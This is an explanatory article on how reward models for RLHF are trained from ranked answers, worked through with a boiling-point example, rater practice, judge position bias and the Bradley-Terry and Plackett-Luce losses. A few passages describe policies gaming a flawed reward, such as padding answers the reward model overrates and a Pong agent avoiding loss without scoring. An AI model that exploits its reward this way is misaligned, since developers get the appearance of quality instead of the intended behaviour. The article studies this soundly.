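# Reward models trained on ranked answers, and the preference datasets they label

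## What a reward model does in training

A reward model is a language model that reads a question and one answer to it and returns a single number. Developers train it on people's rankings of several answers to the same question, until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. The reward model can then score new answers in the raters' place. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged mainly as a way to handle goals that are hard to specify. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write down the rule they used.

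The prompt is the question or instruction, and the policy is the language model in training, which writes the answers. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing an action in a given situation. Here the action is a complete answer. Because a language model picks each word partly by chance, developers can draw several different answers from it for one prompt. The reward is the number that reinforcement learning trains the policy to increase. Supervised fine-tuning, which comes earlier, makes the model more likely to produce text like the good answers people have written.

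One prompt will serve as the example throughout: "At what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres?" Suppose the policy produces four candidate answers.

- Answer A: "About 90 °C, because the air pressure is lower." Correct and concise.
- Answer B: the same correct content, padded to four paragraphs.
- Answer C: "It depends on several factors and tends to differ at altitude." Vague. Nothing in it is false, and it does not answer the question.
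- Answer D: "100 °C, as always." Confident and wrong.

The intended ranking is A, B, C, D. B's only fault is that it wastes the reader's time. C ranks above D because giving the reader no figure is better than giving a false one. Such rankings are relative, and Lambert stresses that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative. For example, the rater prefers C to D even though C is useless.

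The method began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, fitted a reward model to the choices and trained the agent on that model's output. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, which they supplied themselves in under an hour, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the new summaries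 being longer, and controlling for length reduced the preference by about 5%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from a single task to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers. Their raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

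### The three steps of InstructGPT

OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. Such a model may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgment.

The contractors first wrote demonstrations, the kind of answers they thought the model should give. For the boiling-point prompt, a contractor might have written something close to A. OpenAI used these demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, with about 13,000 training prompts from customers and the contractors. The resulting model answers questions and serves as the starting policy for the remaining steps.

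Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine candidate answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. OpenAI took the fine-tuned model, removed the final layer that chooses the next token, and trained the rest to output a score, using a loss that pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's in each pair. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the smaller size to save computation and because training at the larger size could be unstable.

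The last step, reinforcement learning, needed no new human labels. The policy received one of about 31,000 prompts and wrote an answer, the reward model scored that answer as a whole, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy. Roughly, answers that score above what the policy usually achieves on a prompt become more probable and answers that score below it become less probable, so training with a sound reward model shifts probability from D to A.

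The later steps are meant to correct a weakness of training on demonstrations alone. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation training does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. In answer A, "since" for "because" and "100" for "90" are both one-word departures from the demonstration, but a rater who compares whole answers sees at once that only the changed number matters.

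Developers can also repeat the second and third steps, collecting comparisons on the latest policy and training a new reward model on them. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, their agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true goal because it was trained only on comparisons of early play.

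The scores reflect the preferences of the people who ranked the answers and the instructions they were given. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and OpenAI's researchers told them what to look for. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not test this explanation, but it would account for an answer like C doing better than it should.

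### Why raters compare answers

A developer could skip the raters and write a formula for quality. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well without doing what the person wanted. Text has the same difficulty. Researchers had long graded summaries with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries against ROUGE and against their reward model, and human judges preferred the ones optimized against the reward model. On the boiling-point prompt, a formula that counted how many of answer A's words appear in another answer could give the padded answer B full marks.

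Raters could instead give each answer an absolute mark, say from 1 to 7, but one person's 5 is another's 6, and the same person's marks may drift over an afternoon. Christiano and colleagues report that they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They observed this while running the project. Their controlled test measured whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from numerical scores when both come from the task's true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much, but neither was consistently better on the Atari games. The case for comparisons therefore rests more on what people find easy than on a general advantage in training.

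Comparing attempts also requires less skill from raters than demonstrating the task. Raters on the robotics project could recognize a better backflip without having to perform one with a simulated robot's body. A ranking alone loses detail, however. It records that a rater preferred answer A to both B and D, but not that the first preference was a matter of taste and the second a matter of fact.

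### Two uses of a trained reward model

Suppose the trained reward model scores A at 2, B at 1, C at −1 and D at −2. Only the differences between these scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would not change which answer the model ranks higher, or by how much.

In reinforcement learning, these scores act as the reward. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the policy. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way. The reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, and those answers keep changing as the policy changes.

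A reward model can also label a preference dataset. Developers first collect candidate answers, possibly from several models, then score them all and store them in pairs, with the higher-scoring answer labeled "chosen" and the lower-scoring one "rejected". Four answers yield up to six pairs. Other people can then inspect the dataset, filter it, and train new models on it without needing the reward model, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy directly on the pairs. Rejection sampling is a simpler, related method in which developers keep only the best-scoring answers and fine-tune on those.

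The same mistake has different consequences in dataset labelling and in reinforcement learning. If the reward model overrates padding and gives B a 3, the dataset gets a wrong label, B over A. That label doesn't change, but it affects everyone who trains on the dataset. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces more padded answers and may find kinds of padding that score even higher, because optimization in effect searches for whatever the reward model overrates.

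### The objective and the KL penalty

For that reason developers do not simply maximize the score. The usual objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting policy:

objective = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the current policy π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E is the expected value, or average, over prompts and answers. π₀ is the starting policy, normally the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a given prompt, it is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability π gives the answer and the probability π₀ gives it. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant β controls how heavily this divergence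 is penalized, so a larger β keeps π closer to π₀ even when moving further away would raise the reward model's score.

In an example with invented numbers, let β be 0.1, and suppose training has raised the probability of answer A from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio is 4, its natural logarithm is about 1.39, and the penalty is β times that, or 0.14, which reduces A's score from 2 to 1.86. Now suppose the reward model gives a strange piece of text a score of 3, and training has raised its probability from one in a million to one half. The ratio is 500,000, its logarithm is about 13.1, and the penalty is 1.31, which reduces the score to 1.69. After the penalty, the strange text scores lower than A, but with β at 0.01 it would score higher.

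Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the penalty. It encourages the policy to keep exploring and deters it from collapsing into one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy from producing text too different from the reward model's training data, because the model's scores are least reliable on such text.

Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues had more success adding a third term to the objective, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data.

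### Preference training beside checkable rewards

In 2022 this sequence was almost all that developers did to a language model after its initial training on web text. By 2026, according to Lambert, it is one of several components, and most of the new work has gone into reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. This training brings the large gains in mathematics, coding and reasoning. Preference training mainly shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to define, with a smaller gain in ability. Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF.

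The boiling-point example suggests why both are still used. A program that looks for a figure near 90 would pass A and B and fail C and D, but it could not distinguish the concise answer from the padded one, or the vague answer from the false one. Those distinctions require a preference.

Developers combine preference training and checkable rewards in different orders. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on roughly a million preference pairs, then briefly on about 10,000 checkable prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used checkable rewards for a long run early in R1's training and added preference reward models at the end, along with more reasoning problems. In some newer recipes, developers train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one. Lambert helped build Tülu 3 and knows the open recipes at first hand, but much less is certain about the leading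 commercial models, because their developers have not published full training details.

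## How candidate answers are sampled and ranked

Companies publish little about how they collect rankings from people, which Lambert calls one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the largest recent releases of such data come from NVIDIA, including HelpSteer2-Preference. The InstructGPT paper is older, but its appendices describe the collection in enough detail to follow it from the first prompt to the finished ranking.

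### Choosing the prompts

Contractors wrote 6,623 of the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, and customers supplied the rest. OpenAI first needed the contractors' prompts to train an early version of InstructGPT, because customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions. Customers then tried that early version in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, where a recurring notice told them that OpenAI could train on what they typed.

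Ouyang and colleagues dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most about 200 per user, and filtered out personal information. They also put all of each user's prompts in either the training set or a test set. Otherwise the reward model could have done well in tests because it had trained on similar requests from the same user.

Nearly 46% of the customers' prompts asked for writing, such as a story or an advertisement. About 12% were open questions, like the one about the boiling point. Raters therefore spent much more time comparing pieces of writing than comparing factual answers, and a choice between two stories gives a reward model little information about whether the boiling point is 90 or 100.

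### Sampling the answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and so partly determines how much its answers to one prompt differ. Suppose that after the word "About", the model gives "90" three times the probability of "100". At a temperature of 1, it draws them in that ratio. At a temperature of T, the ratio becomes 3 to the power 1/T, which is 9 to 1 at 0.5 and about 1.7 to 1 at 2. Near zero, the model writes almost the same answer every time, so raters have little to compare. At high temperatures, it starts to write nonsense. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, drew eight answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 for one of their tests and excluded the least likely tokens.

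Developers also have to decide which model writes the answers. Most of InstructGPT's answers came from versions of the supervised model, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert recommends on-policy data, meaning answers from the policy in training or at least from closely related models, because each model has its own tendencies. If the policy tends to pad, its samples will include many answers like B for raters to mark down, whereas a model that never pads would produce none. Lambert adds that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, though early reports on Claude and Llama 2 describe repeated rounds of collection that fit the idea.

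A dataset meant for many different users may need more variety. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 30 models from 12 families and told each one to concentrate on helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty, chosen at random. Such a pool is more likely to produce all four boiling-point answers than one good model, whose samples might all be versions of A.

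Developers can sometimes build a pair without a rater. Lambert describes asking a model twice for a poem about a goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence start with "g" and once without it. The developer stores both poems under the stricter prompt and marks the one that obeys it as chosen.

### What the instructions imply for answers A to D

OpenAI found its contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and tested them before hiring. Researchers compared applicants' rankings with their own, checked whether applicants flagged the same passages as sensitive, and graded applicants' written answers to delicate prompts. They looked for about 75% agreement but did not apply this cutoff strictly. Once hired, contractors could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room.

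InstructGPT's labelling instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled the reward model's training data, but in the final evaluations raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. Doing the same in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which the researchers left to later work.

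The published instructions, which come from the final evaluations, determine most of the boiling-point ranking. A ranks above B because, under the instructions, "overly long or rambling answers" are a failure of helpfulness. B ranks above C because both are true, but only B gives the temperature.

C and D are harder to compare, but C should rank higher. Raters should normally prefer the more truthful answer, which is C. They may choose the other answer only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful, and does not concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. D meets only the last condition. Its only claim is wrong by 10 degrees, and a cook who relies on it will take the beans off the stove too early.

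When raters put helpfulness first, as they did for the training labels, the ranking depends on what they take "helpful" to mean. The final instructions define it as following the user's intention and helping with the task, and a false figure does not help. But a rater who takes it to mean responding to the request could well prefer D because it names a temperature. A rater who doesn't know that the boiling point falls with altitude would have even more reason to prefer D.

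Under the instructions, a vague answer can also be misleading. One example is a question about why a politician went to jail, when she had not. An answer that the matter is "not totally clear" counts as misleading because it should have corrected the mistake. C has a milder version of this fault, since it makes the boiling point at 3,000 metres sound less settled than it is. A developer who wants consistent labels for such cases would do better to state in the instructions the rule that puts C above D.

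### Recording the judgment

The contractors first rated each answer on its own, scoring its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about particular faults, such as failing to follow the instruction or giving harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier asked whether the answer was potentially harmful in general, but they dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how someone would eventually use the text.

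The contractors then ranked all the answers to the prompt from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged them to give answers of similar quality the same rank, and dropped the tied pairs when it trained the reward model. Suppose a contractor ranks A first, B second, and C and D, one vague and the other wrong, tied for third. The reward model is trained on the other five of the six pairs, so it learns nothing from this contractor about whether the vague answer is better than the wrong one.

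OpenAI asked for rankings to speed up collection. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give up to 36. A contractor who judged those 36 pairs separately would have to read 72 answers, because each of the nine would appear eight times. The 36 results are not independent, though. If D is the worst of our four answers and a contractor ranks it first, all three pairs containing D are wrong. OpenAI had to adapt its training method to this overlap.

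Many other projects show the rater only two answers and ask how much better one is. Lambert describes a five-point scale with "much better" at each end and a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to choose. Developers on that project and others then reduced each rating to a win for one answer before training. Forced choices add noise when the answers are about equally good. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen that asked him to pick between two answers with very similar content.

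A conversation of several turns usually continues from the answer the rater chose. Whether the person who wrote the prompts should also rate the answers is unsettled, since they may favour a model that agrees with them. Using a separate rater is awkward because the conversation has to wait for their choice.

### Rankings, ratings and pairwise choices

| Method | Work for four answers | What it records | Main drawback |
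|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Read four answers and sort them | The order within all six pairs | No record of how large the gaps are; one misplaced answer spoils several pairs |
| Rating | Read four answers and mark each | A level of quality for each answer | Raters use the scale differently, and many answers get the same mark |
| Pairwise choice | Read two answers for each choice, up to six times | The winner of each pair | Slow if every pair needs a label; separate choices can contradict one another |
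| Graded pairwise choice | The same, with a strength for each preference | The winner and a rough margin | Raters differ in what they call "much better" |

Ratings appear to hold the most information, because they show whether an answer is good as well as whether it is better than another, but they can hide a distinction that a developer needs. On a five-point scale that Lambert gives as an example, 1 means "incorrect or unhelpful". Answer D is incorrect and answer C is unhelpful, so a careful rater could give both a 1, and the pair would be discarded as a tie. Ranking them would force the rater to choose which is better.

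Separate pairwise choices have a different weakness, which is that they can form a cycle. A rater might prefer A to B for its brevity, B to C for its content and, when tired, C to A for its caution. A ranking prevents such cycles, but it also hides the hesitation that produces them, so whether this is an advantage depends on the cause.

According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgments and keep ratings as additional information. Some convert ratings into pairs, as UltraFeedback's developers did by matching a prompt's highest-rated answer with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

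### How often the raters agreed

InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points) when ranking answers. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, without a screening test, and kept their labels out of training. This group agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not bring higher agreement. Researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarization project had agreed 73% of the time.

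Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it may sound. If every pair had a right answer and each rater independently found it with the same probability p, they would both be right or both be wrong with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 0.726 then implies that p is about 0.84. This figure is only a rough guide because raters also disagree over matters of taste, where neither is wrong.

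To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. It could estimate how often its contractors disagreed overall, but for most pairs it could not know whether a second person would have reversed the label.

Human labels remain expensive. Lambert describes a typical small contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and delivering weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer and vendor use the first batches to correct the instructions, and expect to discard more of that data than of the later batches. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors also schedule their workers weeks ahead, which makes it difficult to get a policy's answers ranked while they are still new.

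### Rankings by a model judge

These costs lead many new teams to replace human raters with a model judge, a general language model prompted to compare the answers. Lambert writes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows what mixture of human and model labels goes into their systems. A judge typically receives the criteria, the user's prompt and two candidate answers, marked as first and second, and is asked to name the better one or call a tie. *OSCAR* (2026) describes this kind of comparison as a standard way to evaluate language models, and developers use the same procedure to label training pairs. Instructions for a judge need at least as much care as those for people. A judge told only to prefer the more helpful answer has the same difficulty with C and D as a contractor, but it can't ask anyone for clarification.

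Judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers. Researchers measure this position bias by submitting each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) did so for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, and calculated how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B, for which one position won about 69% of the time. Small and cheap models were the most biased. Models trained to reason at length were less biased, but of the three that the researchers expected to stay below 0.05 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2), only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

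A judge that picks the first answer about half the time on average can still be biased by position, because pairs on which it favours the first answer cancel pairs on which it favours the second. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that with GPT-4.1-mini as judge, the first answer won the majority of verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which could easily happen by chance. But when each question was tested separately, position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29.

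The direction of the bias can vary between tests. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict with the order in 329 cases, and in 273 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned the same way much more strongly. It had 908 such cases, choosing the summary in second place in 794 and the one in first place in only one. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of answers that contain advertising, most of the eight judges leaned towards the second answer, but Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first and GPT-5.4 had no clear lean. A developer therefore can't take a correction for a judge from someone else's test and apply it to new data.

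An answer's position affects the judgment most when the answers are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A judge with some knowledge of physics should prefer A to D in either order. The order is more likely to change its choice between A and B, which are both correct.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. If the judge picks the same answer both times, the developer keeps the label. If its choice changes with the order, the developer records a tie or drops the pair. This doubles the number of calls to the judge and mostly removes pairs whose answers are close in quality. Showing each pair once in random order takes half as many calls and prevents a systematic advantage for either answer across the dataset, but it doesn't correct the individual labels that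 the bias made wrong.

*OSCAR* instead estimates each judge's position bias and removes it statistically. Without that correction, position bias makes a judge seem worse at telling answers apart than it is. For example, suppose a judge would pick the better answer 73% of the time if position had no effect. If a bias towards the first answer raises this to 88% when the better answer comes first and lowers it to 50% when it comes second, the average over both orders is only 69%.

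Order can still affect the score when a judge rates a single answer, because the judge reads a list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines this effect and tests rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in every position.

Swapping the order of the answers cannot remove a bias toward a property of the answers themselves. A judge biased toward long answers will choose the longer one in both orders and pass the check. The same is true of self-preference, a judge's bias toward its own writing or that of related models. *OSCAR* includes separate corrections for length and for answers from the judge's own family. Developers can also choose a judge from a family that wrote none of the candidates, though few strong judges may be left when the pool is as broad as that of Melikidze and colleagues.

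A judge can be perfectly consistent and still disagree with people, for example by always choosing the longer answer. Developers also can't rely on a judge's rank on a single benchmark. In *Reliability without Validity*, 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all of them. It is safer to have people label a sample of the actual prompts and measure the judge against their labels. A sensible standard is the rate at which people agree with each other on the same sample, rather than 100%. For InstructGPT, that rate was about 73%.

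### Choosing which pairs to label

Once a reward model has learned to score correct answers above false ones, another label on such a pair adds little. To avoid this wasted effort, developers can use active selection, in which they train a preliminary reward model, use it to decide which pairs to label next, and update it with the new labels.

Zhao and Jun select pairs whose winner is still in doubt. For each pair, they estimate the score gap and a margin of error. If the interval excludes zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval is. If it includes zero, they subtract the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error to find how much the margin would have to shrink to exclude zero. They request a preference label for the pair with the largest result.

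Here is how that works with invented margins for our example:

- A against D: a gap of 4, give or take 3. The interval runs from 1 to 7, so the winner is clear.
- A against B: a gap of 1, give or take 1.5. The interval runs from −0.5 to 2.5, and the remaining doubt is 0.5.
- C against D: a gap of 1, give or take 2.5. The interval runs from −1.5 to 3.5, and the remaining doubt is 1.5.

Zhao and Jun's method would send C and D to the rater, while a method that picks the pair with the widest margin of error would send A and D. In theory, the two methods can differ greatly in how many labels they need. In an idealized case with 100 unrelated comparisons, one of which has a gap a tenth the size of the others, the widest-margin method needs on the order of 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's needs about 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

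On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, their method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives, including random selection. They trained only a final scoring layer on a fixed 2-billion-parameter model, so the result may not hold for a reward model trained in full. The method also has a practical drawback, because the uncertain pairs are often close calls, on which people are more likely to disagree and model judges are more sensitive to the order of the answers.

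Melikidze and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and look for pairs with a large predicted gap, such as A and D. They rely on earlier findings that a policy learns more from a clear contrast between two answers than from the absolute quality of either. One of their methods draws a plausible score for every answer, allowing for uncertainty, and pairs the highest with the lowest. Using labels from a model judge, they matched or beat standard ways of building a dataset while using as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Their method needs labels for only two answers per prompt, rather than the 30 needed to find the true best and worst.

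The benefit may depend on that varied pool. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested active selection on answers from the policy itself, which they trained with DPO as new labels arrived. They chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap. This gave little or no improvement over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. They suspect that a policy's own fresh answers are informative enough for random choice to work well. Active selection did help Gemma-2B, the policy most prone to collapse in their harmlessness tests, by preventing some severe losses of general ability. They tried one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

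## How rankings become a scoring model

Most reward models learn from rankings using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It is simple enough to work through by hand for the four boiling-point answers.

### The architecture

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. The hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Normally, an output layer turns the latest hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model draws the next token from those probabilities.

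To build a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a much smaller one that returns a single number. The new layer multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. Developers run the prompt and answer through the model together. They read the score at the last token, usually a special end-of-text token, because only the last hidden state can reflect the whole answer. If answers A and B both open with "About 90 °C", the model must give them the same score at that point, because the padding in B has not yet appeared.

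Training adjusts the new layer and normally the rest of the model too. According to Lambert, developers usually go through the comparisons only once, because repeated passes tend to make a reward model overfit, meaning it learns the particular examples and does worse on new ones.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and the probability that item i beats item j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. A reward model's score r can be negative, so developers set the strength equal to e^r, which is always positive:

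P(i beats j) = e^rᵢ / (e^rᵢ + e^rⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by e^rᵢ gives the second. Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Developers then look for the model weights that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a quantity to minimize. For a prompt x with a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the result is

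loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where the logarithm is the natural one. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. When the rejected answer is far ahead, the loss is roughly the size of the gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this training as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, which here is whether the first answer won.

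If Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, the derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected score. Gradient descent therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally strongly. The size of both derivatives, 1 − σ(Δ), is the probability that the model currently gives to the rejected answer being preferred. It is close to 1 when the rejected answer scores much higher than the chosen one, and close to 0 when it scores much lower.

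If every rater prefers A to D, widening the gap between their scores always lowers the loss a little further, so the gradient never quite reaches zero. When raters disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite gap. For example, if 84 out of 100 comparisons favour A over B, the best gap is log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7, where the model's predicted probability that A is preferred is also 0.84.

### Six pairs from one ranking

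Suppose a partly trained reward model scores A at 0.2, B at 0.8, C at 0.9 and D at −0.3. It has put the vague answer first, the padded answer second and the best answer third. Only B and D are in their proper places. The rater's ranking of A, B, C, D gives six pairs:

| Pair, winner first | Score gap | Predicted probability | Loss | Force on each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.6 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
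| A over C | −0.7 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| A over D | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| B over C | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| B over D | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| C over D | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The mean loss is about 0.65, only slightly better than the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score.

The net force on an answer's score is the sum of the forces from the pairs it won minus the sum from the pairs it lost. A won all three of its pairs, so its score rises with a force of about 1.7. B lost to A but beat C and D, and the forces nearly cancel, leaving a small upward force of about 0.1. C's score falls with a force of 0.96 and D's with 0.86. C's falls faster, even though the rater ranked C above D, because D's score is already the lowest and C's is two places too high.

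If training could move the scores directly, one step along the average of these forces would bring them to 0.48, 0.82, 0.74 and −0.44. B would then be above C, but A would still be third. Two more such steps would bring the scores to 0.92, 0.86, 0.49 and −0.67. The answers would then be in the rater's order, and the mean loss would be 0.39.

Training changes the reward model's weights, and the same weights determine the score of every answer to every prompt. A change that raises one answer's score will also raise the scores of other answers that resemble it in some way. This allows the reward model to score answers that no rater has seen, but it also spreads mistakes about one kind of answer to others.

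### Scores belong to one prompt

The loss contains only differences between answers to the same prompt. One could therefore add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing anything the model predicts about preferences. Zhao gives the short proof. If c(x) is a constant that depends on the prompt alone, then

( r(x, y₁) + c(x) ) − ( r(x, y₂) + c(x) ) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and the sigmoid receives the same number as before.

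Rankings don't determine how scores compare across prompts, because raters only compared answers to the same prompt. If the reward model gives answer A a 2 and a poem written for another prompt a 5, the poem isn't necessarily better. A model that scored every poem 10 points lower would fit the rankings equally well. For the same reason, a score of zero has no natural meaning. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all of their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This moved every prompt's scores by the same amount, so it didn't make scores comparable across prompts.

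Those constants do not change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, because adding 10 to the score of every possible answer to a prompt raises the expected reward of all policies equally. They do matter if a developer applies the same cutoff to every prompt and discards answers that score below it, because some prompts could then lose all their answers, including good ones.

### Keeping a prompt's pairs together

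The six pairs in the table contain only four answers, and each answer appears in three pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine answers to a prompt, each answer could affect up to eight separate weight updates, so one pass over the pairs was much like eight passes over the answers.

The researchers stopped the overfitting by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single item in a batch, the group of examples that the model processes before each update. The model scores answers A, B, C and D once each, and the program computes the six losses from those scores and averages them into one contribution to the update. The reward model then predicted held-out comparisons much better. The change also saved computation, because the model processes each answer once rather than once for every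 pair that contains it.

Averaging also stops long rankings from dominating. A ranking of nine answers yields six times as many pairs as a ranking of four, so a plain sum would give its prompt roughly six times the weight, even though the rater ranked only about twice as many answers.

### A loss for the whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model treats the ranking as a single event. It describes a rater who first picks the best of the four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each stage, the probability of picking an answer is its strength e^r divided by the total strength of the answers still available:

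P(A, B, C, D) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D)) × e^r(C) / (e^r(C) + e^r(D))

With the starting scores from the table, this probability is 0.184 × 0.410 × 0.769, or about 0.058. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, about 2.85. If the four scores were equal, each of the 24 possible orders would have a probability of 0.042, for a loss of 3.18. By this measure too, the starting scores are only a little better than equal scores.

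The Plackett-Luce loss of 2.85 is for a whole ranking, so it isn't comparable to the mean pairwise loss of 0.65, which is for a single pair. It is fairer to compare it with the sum of the six pairwise losses, 3.91, which corresponds to a probability of 0.020. This probability is lower than the Plackett-Luce one because Bradley-Terry treats the six comparisons as separate events with 64 possible combined outcomes, 40 of which contain a cycle and so can't form a ranking. Plackett-Luce spreads its probability over only the 24 possible rankings.

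On this example, both losses move the scores in the same directions. Plackett-Luce gives B a larger share of the total increase because, after removing A, it treats B as the top choice among B, C and D.

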